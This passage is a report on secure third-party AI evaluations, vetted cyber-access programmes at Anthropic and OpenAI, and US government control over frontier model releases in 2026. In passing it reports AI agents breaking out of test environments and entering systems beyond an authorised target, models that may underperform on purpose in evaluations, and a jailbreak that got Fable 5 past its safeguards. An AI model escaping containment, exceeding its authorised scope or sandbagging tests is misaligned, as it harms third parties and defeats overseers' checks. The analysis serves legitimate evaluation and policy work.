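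These gaps matter because Google was both the developer under review and the owner of the cloud. The case for enclaves usually rests on the assumption that the cloud company has little reason to cheat, but here the questions were meant to be hidden from that company. The trial's setup protects the questions well against ending up in training data by accident, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to get them. A neutral host and an independent verifier would remove much of the difference between the two levels of protection.

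An institution that both sides trust can also act as the go-between. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a programme in which data owners submit tests and developers submit models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, on subjects such as genomics and public safety. Both sides have to trust NIST to keep the tests out of training.

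### Speed, staff and scale

Trask and colleagues say sealing the hardware slows a model by less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not from the Gemini trial. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips with hooks attached for reading its internals. Sealing the hardware added 33–38% to the running time, compared with about 5–7% in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma attribute the difference to encryption, which slows traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips but barely slows the chips' calculations. Hooks require far more of that traffic. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, but their explanation is plausible.

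The 33–38% is measured against a job that was already slow. Hooks and sealing together increased the job's running time almost fivefold, from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, and most of the increase came from the hooks. Running only the layers under examination in the slow mode should recover some of that time. The slowdown from adding internal access to an enclave therefore looks acceptable. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a standard way to add this access, with a controlled exit for results.

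Staff time may cost more than computing. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review. According to NCC Group (2025), a security review of Private AI Compute, a different Google system that runs AI in protected hardware, took ten consultants a total of 100 person-days. Much of that work would not need repeating for every test. A two-year grant of $10.9 million helped fund OpenMined's development work, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

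Size is a harder limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that enclaves are typically unsuitable for the strongest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. GLM-5.1 would take up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte per weight. Spreading a model over many machines also gives an attacker more to observe, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal something about the model's design. Someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to extract secrets from it, which is a serious worry if the developer owns the building.

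### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short code that reveals nothing about them but ties the developer to that one set. The reviewer then sends a question, and the developer returns the model's answer with a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that answer. To make the proof, software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations and shows that they all hold. The reviewer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

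With this method, the reviewer has to trust the mathematics and the software that translates the model into equations, but not the chip maker or cloud company. A mistake in that software could let a false proof through. The method hides the weights from the reviewer, but it doesn't hide the test from the developer, who has to read the question to run the model. Homomorphic encryption could hide the question too, but it would require even more computing.

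Generating a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. If it took 100,000 times as long, proving one second of computing would take about 28 hours. The AViD summary reports that researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. Until then, a reviewer could ask for proofs of a sample. If a developer committed to 200 answers and had faked 20, asking for proofs of 20 chosen at random would expose at least one fake almost 90% of the time.

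### A secret test that releases only a score

Suppose a reviewer has 200 secret multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and a developer has an unreleased model. They agree to use an enclave that will release one number.

| Item | Who supplies it | Visible to developer | Visible to reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Developer | Yes | Except blacked-out parts |
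| Questions and answer key | Reviewer | No | Yes |
| Grading code | Reviewer | Except blacked-out parts | Yes |
| Signed report on the software | Chip | Yes | Yes |
| Model's answers | Model | No | No |
| Score | Grading code | If both agree | Yes |

Both sides check the signed report, send in their files and approve each other's code. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down, which destroys the encryption key for its memory.

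The model gets 130 of 200 questions right, or 65%. A whole-number score from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information, far too little to reveal the weights to the reviewer or the questions to the developer. Repeated runs weaken this protection, because dishonest grading code could use each score to leak a few bits of something else, and a thousand runs could leak a thousand times as much. Both sides therefore need to limit the number of runs as well as approve the code.

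A score of 65% on 200 questions suggests a true rate of roughly 58–72% on similar questions, allowing for chance. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model clearly knows something about the subject. The result is fairly convincing because a developer has little reason to fake a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge.

A score of 25% would prove much less. The model might not know the answers, or it might have refused to give them, underperformed on purpose, or replied in a format that the grading code couldn't read. The reviewer can't check the answers to see which happened, as AVERI could in the Gemini trial, which returned them to it in encrypted form. A simple compromise is to release the numbers of right, wrong, refused and unreadable answers. These four counts contain only about 20 bits of information and would immediately reveal mass refusals, but they wouldn't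 distinguish deliberate underperformance from ignorance.

The developer might also have loaded a weaker model. The chip's signature covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded afterwards as data, so the agreed code has to compute a fingerprint of the weights and release it with the score. The fingerprint helps only if somebody can compare it with that of the model customers later use. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation, because a developer can commit to the wrong weights and still prove that every answer came from them.

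Engineers are working on ways to verify that the model in public use is the one that was tested. Microsoft's confidential AI service already publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its running software and its system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. If that works, a regulator could confirm that the public is using the model that scored 65%, but could not tell how it will behave on tasks unlike the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to generalize results much beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model.

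## Company programmes that give vetted users a less restricted model

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access programmes, mainly for cybersecurity, through which vetted customers can use a model version that answers requests the public version blocks. These programmes suit security teams that want to use a model in their work, whereas enclaves and supervised rooms help outsiders judge one. Neither company gives out the weights, so each can apply looser safeguards to vetted customers than to the public.

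### One model, several settings

Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its Fable and Mythos models in pairs that share the same underlying model, with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted customers. Mythos now has three safeguard settings, and a customer's approval determines which one applies. The same approval loosens the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which have the same names for all customers.

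To compare access settings, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge per setting (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). For customers without approval, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest tier, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the middle tier, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts (68%).

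The model succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The middle tier therefore removes practically all of the technical protection for this kind of task, and safety depends on Anthropic having approved the right people.

The Defense result offers limited reassurance, because every attempt that got past the classifiers succeeded. If each new attempt had the same 8% chance, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. But the four successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, and a long run of blocked attempts should attract Anthropic's attention. The benchmark measures hacking ability, so it is weak evidence about users who disguise what they are doing.

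OpenAI reduces refusals on its general models for approved accounts and also offers specialised models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, that the public can't use. It tells customers that after approval, an administrator must still turn on the looser setting for particular users or projects, and that the setting must also be on for each request. This keeps a company's ordinary traffic under the standard safeguards, but it won't stop a thief who takes over an approved user's account, because the thief can turn the setting on too.

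### From a closed group to an application form

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, initially giving a closed group access to Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of flaws the model found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted the owners of important software to find their flaws first.

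The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which builds models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers maintain code that much commercial software relies on.

For the June expansion, Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, in more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

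In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not precise. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the public models' safeguards as conservative enough to "block most cyber work". They block defenders as well as attackers, so the company needed a way to restore access for large numbers of defenders.

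On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, a parallel scheme that had given vetted teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. Glasswing members moved into the top tier and kept the models they were using. Individual security researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model that about 50 organisations had in April, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Accepted researchers work under the Defense safeguards, while Glasswing members have far fewer restrictions.

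Approval covers only one field. Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, and the company has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology researchers.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later renamed it Daybreak Access. In August it divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red, and in November it added GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval.

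| Tier | Who may apply | Models with looser safeguards | Work covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Identity check, multifactor authentication, data retention |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Same as Defense | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Proof of testing work, background checks, up to 75 users |
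| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Same as Defense | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Proof that Red Team Access is not enough, managed devices, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI Blue | Adults, companies, governments | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity or business check, internal use only |
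| OpenAI Red | Organisations | Adds GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Advanced authorised testing, research into flaws | Separate approval, single sign-on |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Same as Red | Separate approval, API access only from listed internet addresses by default |

Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models and varies which tasks the models will do. OpenAI also varies which models have looser safeguards, so a Blue customer normally gets them on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. A hospital's security team could therefore analyse malware with Anthropic's best model at the lowest tier, but would need the higher tier to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's best. Anthropic's approach helps more defenders but relies more on classifiers to tell permitted tasks from forbidden ones.

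### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations also give a legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they want to do. An owner or administrator must submit an organisation's application.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires evidence of competence for the Red Team tier. A testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must describe its security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each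 test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

These requirements should keep out impostors and beginners. They also favour people who already have credentials, and they provide evidence only of what a firm has done in the past. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed decisions. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets that access while it waits for a Red Team decision. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

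OpenAI sends companies to Persona, an identity-checking service, for a "know your business" check, then decides for itself whether they are suitable. It considers the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. After approval, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that the customer test the settings by asking the model for a working exploit of a known 2025 flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to run only on the customer's own machine. A refusal may mean that the account is set up wrongly.

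Anthropic may turn down applicants whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm, according to an October version of its rules, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It also considers whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Because some of these concerns are about what others might do with the access, an honest applicant can be rejected.

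### Rules after approval

Anthropic sets stricter account rules for higher tiers. Defense customers need multifactor authentication and must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant logins and can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team customers must already use phishing-resistant logins and devices the organisation controls, limit outgoing network traffic, and run background checks on staff. Specialized customers also need single sign-on and malware protection.

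Customers attest to these controls, so Anthropic relies partly on their word, but it can enforce some of the rules itself. In its developer console, for example, a team that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

By default, approved customers may work only on their own code, products and systems. Researchers can also hunt for bugs independently and report them. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff run the model, and for defensive products whose users can't direct it or see its raw output. It doesn't yet allow products that let customers prompt the model freely. OpenAI limits its programme to internal use and sends firms with outside customers to a separate partner programme.

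Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage in every tier, and it blocks even Red Team customers in real time if they try to deploy ransomware.

Anthropic normally keeps a record of what customers in the programme do with the model, so it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people can review the flags. But some customers have code or incident data that is too sensitive to leave with a supplier. Anthropic lets some organisations with an existing exemption use the programme without retention, and it plans to let others store the records in cloud systems they control. OpenAI requires a separate permission for zero retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, projects with that permission also generally need a system called Private Safety Processing.

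Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a customer for serving outside customers without approval. A customer that has built its security work around Mythos therefore depends on one supplier's judgement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models.

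### What the strongest models can do without safeguards

AISI tested two of the models that OpenAI offers with looser safeguards only to Red customers, and published the results on 1 December 2026. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each took over the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, in every run that finished. They had no help, and because AISI had hardened the network and planted no flaws for them to find, they had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

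The task was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A company with an alert security team might well have noticed the intrusion. But the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was only $168, so an attacker could afford to fail many times or try many companies.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on its scale, and AISI considers its result consistent with that rating. Eight months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. This is a good reason for OpenAI to set stricter requirements for loosening customers' safeguards on Astra than on older models. AISI's test doesn't show exactly what a Red customer can do, because OpenAI reduces refusals for those customers without removing every safeguard.

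### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, and that it found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these flaws are rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

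That estimate depends on how much the partners that didn't reply resemble those that did, and organisations with good results may have been more willing to report them. The survey produced 33 reports, and the partners sorted their findings in different ways. The partners had released only about 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). If those patches were for the same flaws, the partners had fixed about 7% of them.

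Outsiders can't check these numbers, because companies rarely publish the flaws they repair in their own products. Individual accounts are also hard to verify. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) reports that one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in twelve days. Booz Allen thinks the job would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. This account comes from a satisfied customer quoted in Anthropic's marketing, but it is specific and quite plausible.

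The picture is clearer for open-source software, because its maintainers work in public. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count. By 2 November, it had told maintainers of 680 projects about 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the figures as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or about 6%.

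Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, thinks the results fall far short of the launch publicity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites Anthropic's total of 37,966 findings, most of which nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 as "fixed", 15 more than in early September. Its count of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 over the same two months.

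The ledger's 217 fixes and the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard measure different things. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. In September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes, the dashboard showed 421, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger has since gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208, so repairs were continuing, though Garrity is right that they lag far behind discoveries.

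Neither number measures how many flaws were fixed because of Anthropic. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. The growing number of duplicates also suggests that other people, perhaps with other AI tools, are finding the same flaws.

VulnCheck has also counted 442 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, that it can credit to Anthropic. They make up about 0.5% of this year's entries, and attackers are known to have exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the project aims to fix flaws before attackers use them, so a low rate of exploitation would also be expected if the project were working. The count misses flaws that partners found in their own products and repaired quietly.

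Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have checked are genuine. Those are only about 17% of all findings, and the figure counts as genuine both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%.

curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how much depends on the definition of a flaw. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published by November, the project rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, rated six low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Yet Stenberg also wrote that 41 of the 45 identified real problems. Most were ordinary bugs of a kind that no user had ever run into. He had welcomed the reports because they help to improve curl, but was considering whether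 to stop taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

Maintainers also have to do much of the sorting. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source projects by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company launched a free scanner that lets projects request a scan and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. These maintainers volunteered, but the arrangement moves the slowest part of the work from a rich company to people who are often unpaid.

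Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has since published more data and now concedes part of his argument. When it announced a new effort to protect infrastructure and open-source code, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Vetted access has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to confirm each one, write a patch and get users to install it.

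### What vetting cannot stop

A background check doesn't protect an account after somebody steals it. The people who reached Mythos Preview in April did so partly by using the credentials of a contractor whom Anthropic had approved. Phishing-resistant logins and short-lived keys make such theft harder, but more accounts give thieves more chances. If each approved organisation had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss among 200 organisations would be about 87%. Among the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic expects to need access, at least one loss would be nearly certain.

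An employee with a valid login is harder to stop. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could abuse the top tiers, and background checks may identify some of them. Defense Access has no default user limit for organisations, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the account, so its main protection is the Defense classifiers.

Approved testers may also go beyond their permission. Breaking into a client's network takes the same commands with or without the client's consent, and the model usually can't check for consent. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to confirm that they have authorisation, but in its benchmark the classifiers at that access level blocked nothing. Anthropic therefore depends largely on spotting misuse in stored records, which may not exist for a customer with a retention exemption. Closing the account afterwards doesn't stop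 the customer using an exploit they have already copied.

Vetting the user also doesn't ensure that the model behaves. An honest tester can point an AI agent at an authorised target and the agent can still enter someone else's system, as happened in Irregular's evaluations for Anthropic. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's own finding that, in controlled tests, the newest version was less likely to break out of its test environment.

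No programme can control models that other companies build. In June, Anthropic predicted that many developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, defenders will lose their head start between December 2026 and June 2027. At the start of November, nearly nine in ten of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched.

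## Government decisions about who gets a model first

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules of their trusted-access programmes, but since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets their newest models and when. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for early government access. Ten days later the Commerce Department's use of export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

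### From testing to an executive order

Government testing was already routine by then. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements covered testing, and the companies still chose their own customers.

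The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview led officials to consider stricter rules. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be delayed the executive order for weeks. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and Trump signed a version that allows up to 30.

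### What the order says

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* defines the models it covers only by their hacking ability. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

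Under the order, developers give access to "the Federal Government", but the text doesn't name the agency that then examines the model. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the design of the framework, while the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. Yet Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models. Citing The Wall Street Journal, it adds that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect.

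Developers and the government are supposed to choose the trusted partners together. The order gives two purposes for early access, promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria, application procedure or right of appeal. It also doesn't specify who decides when a developer and the government disagree about a customer.

The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners. The digital-rights group EFF describes it as a period before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

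Developers don't have to take part, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. That limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The Commerce Department could already require export licences, and the promise of no preclearance did not protect developers from that power. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the promise means nothing if officials can impose severe restrictions on a model after its release.

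### The Commerce order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

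The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic was defending its product, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could repeat the comparison.

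Officials also said Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a further worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This worry would explain a rule based on nationality much better than the Amazon report does, because an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one.

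Commerce cited two provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because the goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce letter, however, applied to foreigners of every nationality. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented, although it thinks the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk.

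It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have it.

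Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. The essay finds a close parallel in compiled programs, the machine-readable form of software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat showing the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, the risk of copying probably shouldn't make a model's answers a controlled release.

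Members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June that the action was a significant new use of export powers and raised questions for the whole industry, even though it concerned one developer (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, said that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

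### Mythos returns and GPT-5.6 arrives

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions listed in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of trusted partners. Park (2026) reports in *The Federal Gate* that there were about 20 partners and that their names were not public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part.

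A White House official later disputed that OpenAI had received clearance, saying it hadn't needed any, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official was right as a matter of law, since no statute stopped OpenAI from releasing the model to everyone and the agencies hadn't finished the framework that the order told them to design. But two weeks earlier, one letter from the Commerce Department had taken a rival's newest products off the market within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

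| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Small group of Glasswing partners | Not yet announced |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | US organisations, with talks about others | About 20 partners |
| 8 July | Public worldwide | No further change reported | Government limits lifted |

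Commerce lifted the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the public went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a weakness that the government's testers didn't consider serious.

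According to DW, citing Reuters, Lutnick's letter lifting the restrictions tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises restated work the company was already doing, but much of what it promised matches what the voluntary framework asks for, and Anthropic negotiated it while the government was keeping its main product off the market. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

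### An unpublished framework and an unexplained list

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' reprint of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The GPT-5.6 preview makes the sources' account believable, but one preview doesn't establish a standing policy. That same week, the administration launched the clearinghouse that the order had called for, in which government and industry share information about software flaws and decide which to fix first.

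The order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline but did not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details.

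The test questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules for becoming a trusted partner. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners' names or which companies the White House had invited to take part. Smaller AI laboratories objected on commercial grounds. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

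Potential customers were no better informed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, but companies couldn't find out how to get it. A bank that wants looser safeguards from Anthropic can read the requirements and fill in a form, but the government had published no requirements for joining its list. The framework itself was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

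As of December 2026, the June restrictions no longer apply, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models to the public. Early access depends on the executive order, the companies' agreements with CAISI, and any further terms in the unpublished framework. US officials also help review applications for Anthropic's top cyber tier. Several bills before Congress would give the government formal powers over releases, but none has become law. Congress also has not passed anything to stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one of 12 June.

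### Arguments over the government's role

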